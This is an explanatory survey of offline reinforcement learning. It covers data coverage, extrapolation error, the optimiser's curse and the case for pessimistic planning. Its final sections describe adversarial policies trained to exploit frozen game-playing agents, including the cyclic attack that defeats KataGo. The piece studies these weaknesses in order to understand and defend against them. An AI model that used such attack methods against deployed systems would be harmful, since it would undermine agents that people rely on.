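# Adversarial environments in poorly visited states and the case for pessimistic planning

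## What does a learned policy know about states its data never reached?

Reinforcement learning is machine learning for sequences of decisions. A program observes its situation, takes an action and receives a reward, and its action helps determine the next situation. From many such steps it learns a rule for acting, called a policy, that collects as much reward as possible over time. Most of these programs learn by trial and error, but some have to learn from old records. No set of records contains every situation the policy may meet, so the policy's actions in the missing ones are guesses.

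### The basic terms

The usual mathematical description is the Markov decision process, which came out of operations research in the 1950s. A *state* describes the situation at one moment. An *action* is one of the options available in that state, and a *reward* is a number that scores the step. The *environment* determines the next state and the reward after each action, often with randomness. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action in each state.

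The *value* of a policy from a given state is the total reward it can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. A *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much less. For a policy $\pi$ that starts in state $s$ and earns reward $r_t$ at step $t$, the value is the average, over all the ways things might turn out, of the discounted sum:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big]$$

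Suppose a hospital program sets a patient's fluid dose once an hour. The state is the patient's blood pressure, low or normal, and the actions are a standard dose and a double dose. Each hour of normal pressure earns a reward of 1, each hour of low pressure earns 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. Pressure that stays normal is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. Suppose also that the standard dose returns low pressure to normal within the hour half the time, and that normal pressure then stays normal. The policy of always giving the standard dose then has a value of about 8.2 for a patient who starts with low pressure.

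### Learning from records alone

In offline reinforcement learning, also called batch reinforcement learning, a program learns only from a fixed dataset. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe the dataset as a list of transitions, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The transitions come from an earlier policy, called the behaviour policy, which might be the habits of a hospital's doctors or an older control program. The learner cannot try other actions during training, and its policy acts in the real environment only once it is finished.

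People accept this restriction because trial and error can be slow, expensive or dangerous. Levine and colleagues rule out letting a half-trained policy treat patients. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, point out that in medicine, education and online services, human beings are part of the environment and nobody has an accurate simulator of them. A learner that experiments makes its worst decisions early, when it has seen the least, and in these settings real people would bear the consequences. A kitchen robot can practise safely enough, but logs from all its earlier tasks might greatly reduce how much practice it needs. Levine and colleagues imagine a robot that has cooked soup with onions and meat, and soup with carrots and cucumbers, and combines what it learned from both to make soup with onions and carrots.

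Medical studies often use historical records both to learn a policy and to check it. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* includes a review of 50 healthcare studies of offline learning from 2016 to 2026. Only three tested their models in a prospective trial on people. Two used a simulated environment, and the other 45 relied on historical data alone.

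### Coverage

Whether a dataset suits a policy depends on where that policy would go. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, express this through visitation frequencies. For every pair of a state $s$ and an action $a$, they add up the probability that the policy is at that pair at each step, discounting later steps as before:

$$d^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\,\Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a)$$

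The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the frequencies sum to 1. Coverage then comes down to a comparison with $d^{D}(s,a)$, the frequency of the same pair in the data. The standard measure is the largest ratio over all pairs:

$$C_{\pi} = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{D}(s,a)}$$

A ratio near 1 means the data look much like the policy's own experience. If the policy visits a pair that is missing from the data, Jiang and Xie set the ratio to infinity.

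Suppose a patient arrives with low pressure, and a new policy gives a double dose whenever pressure is low. If the double dose works at once, the policy uses it only in the first hour, and its visitation frequency for the pair (low pressure, double dose) is 0.1. If that pair appears in one record in a thousand, the ratio of the policy's frequency to the dataset's is 100. If the double dose doesn't work, the pressure stays low and the policy gives a double dose every hour, so its frequency rises to 1 and the ratio to 1,000. So nobody can determine a new policy's coverage from the dataset alone, because the policy's visits depend on how the environment responds, which is uncertain.

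Theorists often ask only that the data cover one good policy, because covering every policy would take too much data. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, illustrates this with the board game Go, where some policy can reach almost any position, so data spread evenly over all positions would have to be enormous. Chen and colleagues note that when the one covered policy is the best one and the records come from near-experts, the ratio is close to 1 and simple imitation may be enough.

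A second way to require less of the data is to assume some structure. Jiang and Xie show that if the value is a weighted sum of a few known features of each state and action, the data need only cover the combinations of features that the policy encounters. Estimates can then be sound even for state-action pairs that never occur in the data and have an infinite ratio. But they are sound only if the assumed structure holds, and records from the familiar region may not reveal that it fails elsewhere.

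### Why a better policy leaves the data behind

A policy that copies the doctors will do about as well as they do. To do better, it must act differently in some cases, which is why Levine and colleagues describe offline learning as a matter of "what if" questions. Different actions also lead to different states. Patients given several double doses in a row may develop a condition that no recorded patient had, and the policy must then choose a treatment for it.

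Even a policy that only tries to imitate can drift in this way, as Levine and colleagues illustrate with an older result. Suppose that every state in the dataset is labeled with the best possible action, and that a program learns to copy the labels with an error rate of $\epsilon$ on states like the recorded ones. Over $H$ steps, the best general guarantee is of order $H^{2}\epsilon$ mistakes, compared with about $H\epsilon$ if the error rate held at every step. The guarantee is weaker because a single mistake can carry the program into a state unlike any in the dataset, where the error rate no longer applies and it may keep making mistakes until the end. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the two formulas give 10 mistakes and 0.1 mistakes. The program can get close to the smaller figure if it is allowed to act and an expert then labels the states it reaches, but offline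 learning does not permit this.

### What the data leave open

A dataset shows how the environment behaves only where data was collected. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) formalize this in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. The observed frequencies determine the best-fitting model of the environment on the recorded state-action pairs, and the model is undefined on all other pairs. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (2022) concludes that many different decision processes can behave identically on the recorded states and actions but differ in their transitions and rewards everywhere else.

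The *plausible set* contains every environment that the dataset does not rule out. Suppose the doctors gave only standard doses. In one plausible environment, the double dose always restores normal pressure within the hour, and the policy of doubling the dose has a value of 9 for a patient with low pressure. In another, the double dose overloads the patient and the pressure never recovers, so the policy has a value of 0. The hospital's records fit both environments equally well. The policy of giving the standard dose has a value of 8.2 in both.

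Where the data are sparse rather than absent, the set of possible environments is smaller but still large. One record of a double dose working rules out an environment in which it never works, but is only weak evidence against one in which it works a third of the time. Someone has to choose how unlikely an environment must be before it is excluded. *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* (2022) describes the common choice, a set large enough to contain the true transition probabilities with some chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. Assumptions also shrink the set. A doctor who assumes that similar doses have similar effects can exclude many environments that the records alone would not.

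### Predictions without observations

A neural network's output shows none of this uncertainty. A network trained to predict the next state or the value of an action returns a number for any input, even one far from all its training data. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) explains where the number comes from in one common design, the ReLU network, whose output consists of straight pieces joined at breakpoints. Training moves the breakpoints to where they help fit the data. A breakpoint beyond the data would not improve the fit, so the last piece continues indefinitely. The network performs the same calculation there as on familiar inputs, so the result looks just as definite.

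Such guesses often follow a pattern. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) finds that ReLU networks extend a straight-line relationship correctly if the training data cover enough directions, but generally go wrong on other shapes. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) finds that, as inputs move away from the training data, predictions often move towards a constant close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. Suppose the doctors varied the patient's standard dose a little, and slightly larger doses worked slightly better. A network that extends the trend will predict an excellent result for the double dose, while one that falls back on the average will predict an ordinary result. Neither prediction is based on data from a double dose, and both are wrong if that dose floods the patient's lungs.

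The designer's choices can largely determine how a network behaves outside its training data, as Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) show in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* They trained the same kind of network twice on a sine wave between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, once with the plain number $x$ as input and once with $\sin x$ and $\cos x$. Both versions fitted the training range with an error of about 0.3 per cent. From $\pi$ to $3\pi$, the first had an error of 155.9 per cent and the second 0.3 per cent. The second did well because its inputs repeat with the same period as the curve. A certain ninth-degree polynomial stays within about 1.1 per cent of the sine wave over the training range but diverges sharply outside it. If that polynomial had been the true curve, the second network's error would have been 99.8 per cent.

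With exact data, one could still tell those two curves apart by their small differences. But real records contain noise, and Aguilar and colleagues prove that once the noise swamps the gap between two candidates, no test on data from the training range can reliably pick the right one. This includes the usual check of measuring error on held-back data, so a low error on held-back records of standard doses is very weak evidence about double doses. Observations from just outside the range can identify the right candidate, because the candidates begin to separate there, but an offline learner cannot collect them.

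### Two kinds of uncertainty

The hospital program faces two kinds of uncertainty. The standard dose works half the time. More records would make that figure more precise, but even a million of them would not show whether the dose will work in the coming hour. Researchers call this *aleatoric* uncertainty, and as *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) notes, it would remain even with infinite data. The boundary between the two kinds is not quite fixed. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that measuring additional features can reduce randomness that looked irreducible. For example, adding a kidney function test to the description of the state might separate the patients who respond to the standard dose from those who do not.

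The program lacks knowledge about the double dose, which somebody could in principle obtain. This is *epistemic* uncertainty. More data would remove it, but *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) states that the data must cover the inputs in question. Another million records of standard doses would not reduce the uncertainty about the double dose.

Ni and colleagues built a small example that separates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing data, from randomness in the outcomes themselves. A gambler has two slot machines. The first pays out half the time, and the dataset contains only plays of that machine. They trained a group of models on this dataset and compared their predictions of each machine's average payout. The predictions nearly coincided for the first machine, even though each play is a coin toss, but their spread was about ten times as large for the second. Many methods use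 this disagreement to estimate epistemic uncertainty. The estimate is imperfect because models that share a design may make the same unsupported prediction about an unseen state, and their agreement can then be mistaken for knowledge.

A planner can average over the outcomes of the coin toss because the odds are known. The data give no odds for the second machine or the double dose, so the planner must choose which plausible environments to prepare for, or how to weigh them. When a policy has to act where its data are thin, should its designers plan for the worst environment consistent with the data, or for a more likely one? How much loss does planning for the worst prevent, and how much reward does it give up?

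## Why does planning on a favourable guess lead a policy into trouble?

Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels between two rooms. All its recorded trips went through one corridor and paid 6 on average. A shortcut runs through a wing that nobody has surveyed. Quicker trips paid more in the records, so the learned model predicts 10 for the shortcut. But the wing may contain a staircase, and the records are consistent with any payoff from -20 to 10.

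Naive planning compares the shortcut's predicted reward of 10 with the corridor's 6 and sends the robot through the shortcut. If the shortcut's true reward is -20, the robot gets 26 less than it would have in the corridor. Naive planning treats both predictions the same way, even though the corridor's is an average over many trips and the shortcut's isn't based on any.

Each step leading to this loss is reasonable by itself. The designers fit a model to the dataset, and the model extrapolates to the unsurveyed wing. A search program compares many policies inside the model and returns the one with the highest predicted value. The designers then deploy that policy and get their first evidence about the wing from the true environment.

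*Model exploitation* occurs when a policy scores well in a learned model because the model is wrong. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) illustrates this with a maze in which the learned model lets an agent pass through a wall and reach the goal in 3 steps instead of 7. In one of the paper's tests, models trained on 500 recorded moves correctly predicted about 88 per cent of the moves in a 10-by-10 maze. A single wrong prediction among the other 12 per cent is enough to mislead a planner if it lets the agent through a wall on a shorter path.

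### The optimiser's curse

The planner picks the route with the highest estimate, and an estimate can be high because the route is good or because the model greatly overestimates it. The planner therefore tends to favour overestimated routes. The model presumably underestimates other routes, so the errors would cancel if the planner picked a route at random.

Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The Optimizer's Curse* that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their example, which the EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options each have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, all of which is error. With 30 such options, the average disappointment would be about 2, and with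 1,000 it would be about 3.2.

The curse is worst where data are scarce, because the model's errors are larger there. Suppose the corridor is known to be worth 6 and several unsurveyed shortcuts are each truly worth 0. The model's estimates for the shortcuts are right on average but have a standard deviation of 5. A single shortcut gets an estimate above 6 about 12 per cent of the time. With ten shortcuts, at least one beats the corridor about 71 per cent of the time, and with a hundred it is almost certain. Each time this happens, the search leads the robot into a shortcut and it gets 0 instead of 6, even though the model has no general tendency to overestimate unsurveyed routes.

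Smith and Winkler propose a milder remedy than assuming the worst. They adjust the estimates with Bayesian methods, which pull an uncertain estimate back towards what one expected beforehand.

### A thousand actions

*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) gives an extreme example of the curse. The environment has one state and 1,000 actions, and every action yields a reward of either 1 or 0. One good action yields 1 with probability 0.99, and the dataset contains 10,000 trials of it. Each of the other 999 actions yields 1 with probability 0.01, and the dataset contains one trial of each. Naive planning chooses the action with the highest average reward in the dataset.

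The good action's average will be close to 0.99. It reaches 1 only if all 10,000 trials succeed, which has probability $0.99^{10000}$, or about $10^{-44}$. Each bad action has a single trial, so its average is either 0 or 1, and about ten of the 999 will have an average of 1. The probability that none of them does is $0.99^{999}$, about 4 in 100,000, so naive planning almost always picks a bad action. The predicted reward is then 1, but the action's true average is 0.01, compared with 0.99 for the good action.

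Even after a million trials, the good action's average would still be just below 1, so it would still rank below any bad action whose only trial succeeded. A second trial of each bad action would help much more. A bad action succeeds in both trials with a probability of only 1 in 10,000, so the chance that any of the 999 keeps a perfect record falls to about 10 per cent. A third trial would reduce it to about 0.1 per cent. Real logs tend to gain more trials of the good action instead, because the people who produce them keep doing what already works.

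Buckman and colleagues admit that the example may look contrived, but reply that choosing one action out of 1,000 resembles choosing one policy in an environment with many states. Two actions in each of 20 states already give more than a million policies that pick a fixed action in each state. Most of these policies have little data, since records usually come from a few similar policies, such as those of experts. Good policies are also rare in most real tasks, so a policy that looks best because of an error is probably a bad one. The analogy is not exact, because policies that pass through the same states are evaluated on the same records. Their errors are therefore related, and a million policies give fewer than a million independent chances for an error to make a bad policy look best.

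### Splitting the loss

Buckman and colleagues also derive a general bound on what a planner can lose. Let $V(\pi)$ be the true value of a policy and $\hat V(\pi)$ its predicted value. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy, and $\hat\pi$ the policy that planning selects because its predicted value is highest. For any other policy $\pi$ that one cares to use as a comparison, the loss is the sum of four differences:

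$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)=\underbrace{V(\pi^*)-V(\pi)}_{\text{shortfall}}+\underbrace{V(\pi)-\hat V(\pi)}_{\text{underestimate}}+\underbrace{\hat V(\pi)-\hat V(\hat\pi)}_{\text{predicted gap}}+\underbrace{\hat V(\hat\pi)-V(\hat\pi)}_{\text{overestimate}}$$

The terms in between cancel, so this holds for any numbers. In the robot's case, suppose the shortcut actually pays -20 and the corridor is the comparison. The corridor is the best policy and the model predicts its payoff correctly, so the shortfall and the underestimate are both 0. The predicted gap is 6 - 10 = -4 and the overestimate is 10 - (-20) = 30, so the total is 26.

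The predicted gap can never be positive, because $\hat\pi$ has the highest predicted value of all, so leaving it out can only make the total larger. Nobody knows in advance which policy planning will select, so the bound has to allow for the largest overestimate of any policy. The comparison policy, on the other hand, is a free choice, and one may take whichever gives the smallest total:

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\min_{\pi}\Big\{\big[V(\pi^*)-V(\pi)\big]+\big[V(\pi)-\hat V(\pi)\big]\Big\}+\max_{\pi}\big[\hat V(\pi)-V(\pi)\big]$$

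The minimum is small as long as at least one good policy's predicted value is not much too low, which is usually true when the dataset includes some expert records. The maximum is small only if no policy's predicted value is much too high, and naive planning can generally rely on that only if the data are informative about every policy. In the thousand-action example, the 10,000 trials reduce the minimum to almost zero, but the maximum stays at 0.99. Pessimistic planning aims to reduce the maximum.

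Overestimates can do more damage than underestimates. Suppose the model predicts -100 for a route that is truly worth -5. The robot should avoid that route anyway, so the error does no harm. Underestimates matter only when they affect good policies, and the damage is limited if even one good policy is not underestimated. But a single overestimate, on any policy, can lead the robot to choose that policy if the error is large enough to make it look best.

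An underestimate can still lead to a large loss. If the model predicts 2 for a shortcut that is truly worth 10, the robot stays in the corridor and loses only 4. If the shortcut were worth 100, it would lose 94. The asymmetry in the bound concerns how many predictions have to be right, while the loss from each kind of mistake depends on the payoffs.

The bound is also a worst case. Buckman and colleagues prove that some environments reach it, and they accept that many do not. They expect real tasks to come close to it, because good policies are rare and researchers have often observed overestimation in deep reinforcement learning.

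### Why errors grow away from the data

In a task with many steps, a policy's choices also determine how far it travels from its data. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a procedure they call Batch, which collects data once, fits a model, computes a good policy for that model and deploys it. They work with costs instead of rewards. If $J(\pi)$ is the total discounted cost of a policy, then for any comparison policy $\pi$ they prove that

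$$J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi)+\epsilon_{\text{plan}}+\frac{C_{\hat\pi}+C_{\pi}}{2}\cdot\frac{\gamma\,\Delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}\cdot\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the model's average one-step prediction error on the kind of data it was fitted to, $\Delta$ is the gap between the highest and lowest cost of a step, and $\epsilon_{\text{plan}}$ allows for imperfect planning inside the model. $C_{\hat\pi}$ and $C_{\pi}$ are the two policies' coverage ratios.

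Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, step costs are between 0 and 1, and the prediction error is 0.01. No two policies can then differ by more than 10 in total cost. If both coverage ratios are 1, the bound's last term is 0.9, which is a useful guarantee. If the new policy's ratio is 100, the last term is about 45, and the bound guarantees nothing because the loss can't exceed 10 anyway.

Ross and Bagnell regard $C_{\pi}$ as unavoidable, since no method can guarantee matching a policy that mostly visits states where data are scarce. They see $C_{\hat\pi}$ as the real weakness of Batch. Where data are scarce, the model may greatly underestimate the cost of a region, and planning then selects a policy that goes there, which makes this ratio large. If the data come from running an existing policy, the ratio can be infinite and the new policy can be arbitrarily worse than the old one, even if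 the model fits the data well. If the reward for the robot's shortcut could be -2,000 instead of -20, the model would fit the corridor records just as well, and the loss could be 2,006.

The experiments used a simulated helicopter, which the program had to learn to hover and to fly in circles with its nose pointing at the centre. They compared Batch with an iterative method that gathers half its data by flying the current policy and then refits its model. Each method was tried with three sources of data: states close to the desired flight path, an expert controller, and an expert controller with added noise. When hovering, Batch did well with only one of the three sources, while the iterative method did well with all of them. Both methods used the same type of model and the same number of samples, so the difference came from which states the data covered.

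Training can widen the gap further. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, point out that a learner evaluates a long series of candidate policies that move further and further from the policy that produced the data. The later candidates have the highest predicted values, but the dataset contains the least information about them.

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, observed the result in 31 tasks, including robot movement and simple games. They used DreamerV3, a program that learns a model and trains its policy entirely on simulated experience from that model. One learner collected its own data as it trained. Two offline learners received the same data but could not collect more, and generally did worse. In a maze, the online learner reached the goal and both offline learners failed. Places on the online learner's final route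 appeared a median of 650 times in the records, compared with 54.5 and 37 for the offline learners' routes.

Chen, Shi and colleagues suggest that the trouble comes from model errors that are never corrected. When the online learner's model overestimated the return from some states, its policy visited them, and the new data corrected the model. The offline learners' policies exploited other errors, which their fixed data never corrected. Once such a policy reaches an unfamiliar state, its mistakes compound, as they do in imitation learning, until the trial ends or the policy happens to return to a familiar state. Letting an offline learner collect about a tenth of its data itself was enough to restore its performance.

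In their experiments, giving the offline learners the online learner's own model removed most of the gap in some tasks but left a large one in others, so bad models are only part of the cause. In Space Invaders, an offline learner did as well as the online learner and learned faster. A policy in an unfamiliar state may also choose a good action by luck, or the environment may offer few ways to make a mistake.

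A better model reduces these risks but rarely removes them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks any two policies in the opposite order from the true environment. The paper proves that if policies may change their rule over time, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the environment does or gives them all the same value. However, the reversal may be tiny, and a search may never come across the two policies. For a looser definition with some tolerance, the paper derives a planning horizon short enough to rule out exploitation.

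### Learning values without a model

Many programs skip the model and learn values directly. Q-learning, the best-known method, estimates $Q(s,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing the best actions afterwards. For each recorded step with reward $r$ and next state $s'$, it moves the estimate towards

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

This is *bootstrapping*, because it updates one estimate from another. The maximum runs over every action available in $s'$, including those that nobody recorded there. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the maximum selects an estimate that is too high, and bootstrapping then passes the error back to earlier states.

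Suppose the hospital program has only records of standard doses, and its network returns 12 for a double dose at low pressure. No treatment can be worth more than 10, but the records contain nothing to correct the number. Half the time, the standard dose restores normal pressure, which is worth 10. Otherwise the pressure stays low, and the program values that state at 12, the highest estimate for any dose there. The estimate for the standard dose then settles at 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 12) = 9.9 instead of the correct 8.2. This error remains even with millions of accurate records of the standard dose.

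Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this *extrapolation error*. Missing data is one source. Another is that a small sample gives the wrong frequencies for what happens next. Training adds a third, because it gives the most weight to common records, so a network can fit poorly on the states a new policy would visit even if the dataset includes them. For environments with finitely many states, they write the error $\epsilon(s,a)$, the true value minus the estimate, as

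$$\epsilon(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\big[p(s'|s,a)-p_D(s'|s,a)\big]\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V_D(s')\big]+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,\epsilon(s')$$

In this formula, $p$ gives the true probabilities of the next state, $p_D$ the frequencies in the dataset, $V_D$ the values estimated from the dataset, and $\epsilon(s')$ the average error over the policy's actions in the next state. The first sum is the error from this step, which is zero if the recorded frequencies match the true probabilities. The last sum is the error from later states, and no number of records at $(s,a)$ will remove it.

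They also prove that learning without a model from a fixed dataset is equivalent to planning with one. Q-learning with a finite table of values converges to the best values for a made-up environment. In that environment, recorded actions lead to next states with their recorded frequencies, and an unrecorded action ends the episode with a payoff equal to its initial value in the table. Unrecorded actions therefore look poor if the table starts at zero and rewards are positive, but they look excellent if it starts high, and nothing in the dataset can lower their values. When a neural network replaces the table, its extrapolation determines these payoffs.

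The same optimism can be useful to a learner that collects its own data. If it overrates an action, it tries the action, observes the result and lowers the estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues removed this correction by training a standard algorithm, DDPG, on three fixed datasets from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The first came from a learner that had explored widely for a million steps. The second came from a learner that was still training, and a second learner trained alongside it on the same records. The third contained a million steps by an expert.

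The offline learner did much worse than the policy behind the data in all three cases. In the shared-data test, the gap was large in every trial. The failure was clearest with the expert data. The learner soon moved to actions the expert had never taken, its value estimates grew without limit, and it failed to learn the task. Because the data contained only good behaviour, the learner had no examples of bad actions to bring its estimates down.

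### When the state itself is rare

Bootstrapping only from actions that are common in the data is an obvious fix, but it can still fail. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) presents two small environments in which earlier methods of this kind do so. One is a combination lock with two actions per step. The methods that fail there check how often the data-collecting policy chose an action *in a given state*, but not how often the state occurs. If a state appears only once in the dataset, the action taken there has a frequency of 100 per cent, so it passes the check even though its estimated value rests on a single outcome.

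The other environment defeats a method that copies the data-collecting policy wherever data are scarce. Copying that policy works if someone supplies the true one. But in a hospital, nobody can write down exactly how the doctors decide, so the program must estimate their policy, and where records are rare that estimate is as unreliable as any other.

In this environment, Liu and colleagues ran each method 100 times at each dataset size and counted how often it found the best policy. For the earlier methods, the success rate fell as the dataset grew and recovered only when the dataset became very large. Suppose a misleading event happens once in 1,000 steps. A dataset of 100 steps probably does not contain the event, so it does no harm. A dataset of 1,000 steps contains it about once, which is enough to produce an estimate but not a reliable one. A dataset of 100,000 steps contains it about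 100 times, which is enough for a reliable estimate.

Theorists had often avoided such cases by assuming that the data cover every policy. Liu and colleagues object that this excludes problems that ought to be easy. If there are two actions and nearly all the records are of the good one, the data are good enough to act on, but the assumption fails because some policy always takes the bad one. They add that medical records may include very few decisions with a poor prognosis, or none. Doctors presumably avoided those treatments because they expected them to go badly. The unrecorded treatments may therefore be worse on average than the recorded ones, and a model that extrapolates from the recorded treatments will tend to overestimate the unrecorded ones.

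## In what sense is the unseen environment adversarial?

Theorists often treat the unseen part of an environment as an adversary, even when the danger is something like a staircase in the unsurveyed wing, which was not built to catch the robot and does not react to its plans. This can have three meanings, which justify different precautions. They may mean that, in a proof, an imaginary adversary picks the worst environment that fits the data. They may mean that a planner's search keeps finding places where its model is too favourable, so the environment looks hostile even though it does not respond to the planner. Or they may mean a real opponent, who can steer play into states that the policy has rarely visited.

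### An adversary in a proof

Suppose two buildings have identical corridors, and all recorded trips in both went through the corridor, with an average reward of 6. Each building also has a shortcut, which gives a reward of 10 in one building and -20 in the other. No recorded trip used the shortcut, so the records from the two buildings look the same. A learning program given the same records must make the same choice, so it can't pick the shortcut in the safe building and the corridor in the dangerous one. It would get 4 less than it could have in the safe building if it always picked the corridor, and 26 less in the dangerous one if it always picked the shortcut.

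The program could also choose at random. If it takes the shortcut with probability $p$, its average loss in the worse of the two buildings is

$$\max\{\,4(1-p),\; 26p\,\}$$

This is smallest, about 3.5, when $p$ is 2/15. No program can guarantee a smaller loss in both buildings, however many corridor trips it has on record. Formal lower bounds on what any learner can achieve use the same kind of argument.

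The adversary is like a critic who reads the policy and then picks the building where that policy does worse. The building doesn't change after that. If the policy always takes the shortcut, the critic picks the building with the staircase. A policy that stays in the corridor earns 6 in both buildings, so the staircase can't reduce what it earns.

Pessimistic planning uses a slightly different criterion, the highest guaranteed reward. Any chance of taking the shortcut lowers the average reward in the dangerous building below 6, so a pessimistic planner never takes it, even though a small chance of doing so would reduce the largest possible loss from 4 to 3.5.

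The argument limits what anyone can promise from the records alone, but it doesn't make the staircase likely. If the designers believe there is a staircase with probability $q$, the shortcut's average reward is $10-30q$, which is higher than the corridor's if $q$ is below about 13 per cent. The records contain no information about $q$, but building plans or experience with similar buildings might. Designers who have evidence that $q$ is below this threshold, and who can tolerate an occasional loss of 26, have a good reason to take the shortcut. They have a good reason to plan for the worst if they lack such evidence or if their robot would not survive the fall.

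### An indifferent environment that looks hostile

Because of the optimiser's curse, a robot that plans naively keeps choosing routes that are worse than its model predicted, even if the model's errors are random.

The designers could distinguish this from real hostility by picking routes at random. An unbiased model's predictions for those routes would be right on average. But if an opponent saw each choice and then rearranged the building, even random routes would turn out worse than predicted.

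If selection is the only problem, correcting for it is enough, and this correction is usually milder than assuming the worst. Suppose the true payoffs of unsurveyed shortcuts vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 5, and the model's errors also have a standard deviation of 5. The Bayesian adjustment that Smith and Winkler recommend halves every estimate. A predicted payoff of 10 becomes 5, so the robot stays in the corridor, but a predicted payoff of 14 becomes 7, which is enough for it to take the shortcut. A planner that assumed the worst reasonably likely payoff would refuse both shortcuts, because even the second could plausibly be worth 0.

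The adjustment requires knowing how much the payoffs of unsurveyed shortcuts vary. When this is unknown, planning for a bad case is a cruder substitute. It also protects against a model that is wrong in the same direction everywhere, a possibility the calculation above assumes does not occur.

### Opponents who look for the gaps

In a game, the other player's actions help determine the next state. A policy trained against ordinary opponents has data mainly on the states those opponents lead to, and a new opponent may lead to others.

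In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested this with simulated robots in four two-player games, including penalty kicks, sumo wrestling and a game in which a runner must get past a blocker. Other researchers had already trained the players for at least 680 million time steps by self-play, in which a policy improves by playing against versions of itself. Gleave and colleagues froze one player, the victim, and trained a new opponent against it for 20 million steps. The new opponent could observe the victim's actions but not its network. Because the victim no longer changed, it was part of the new opponent's environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm could search for its weaknesses.

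In the blocking game, an ordinary blocker stopped the runner 47 per cent of the time, and the newly trained blocker stopped it 86 per cent of the time. The new blocker fell to the ground in a contorted position and stayed there, and the runner then fell over without being touched. Gleave and colleagues call such an opponent an *adversarial policy*. To find out how it won, they gave the runner a fixed, false reading of the blocker's position. The runner then won 99 per cent of its games against the adversarial blocker, although it did worse than before against the ordinary one. This suggests that the adversarial blocker had won almost entirely because of how the runner reacted to seeing it, rather than by physically blocking it.

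Unfamiliarity alone did not explain the victim's losses in the blocking and sumo games, where opponents that moved at random or lay still won less than 1 per cent of the time. In some of the penalty games, such opponents won 30 to 50 per cent of the time. The activity inside the victim's network was about as unusual against a random opponent as against an adversarial one. Most unfamiliar states in blocking and sumo were therefore harmless, and the adversarial policy won because training had found the harmful ones. A naive planner can defeat itself in the same way, because searching a model for high predictions can lead it to the model's errors.

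The attack did not always work. In sumo, where a player that falls over loses at once, the adversarial policies knelt in the middle of the ring. This beat one of the three victims 88 per cent of the time but did worse than ordinary opponents against the other two. The attack did worse still when the players had simpler four-legged bodies, perhaps because the adversary then controlled fewer of the numbers the victim observed.

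### Superhuman Go programs

The robots in those games were not especially good players, so better training might have removed their weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, then the strongest public Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). KataGo learns by self-play and searches ahead before each move. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines. At 4,096 visits, it is already much stronger than the best human players.

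The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. Their first adversary won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. Training the adversary took 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that prevented such passes, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

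They repeated the attack against the corrected program and found a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. The new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group and then slowly surrounded it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the group. This *cyclic* adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. With ten million visits, which would take more than an hour per move on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games.

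The cyclic adversary plays Go so poorly that amateurs beat it. Its training used about 14 per cent as much computing power as KataGo's. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method by studying the adversary's games and then won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. The researcher won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

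KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its self-play games, 0.08 per cent at first, from cyclic positions. By May 2023 the original adversary had become almost harmless. But after further training against the improved versions, the adversary won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, again by capturing a ring.

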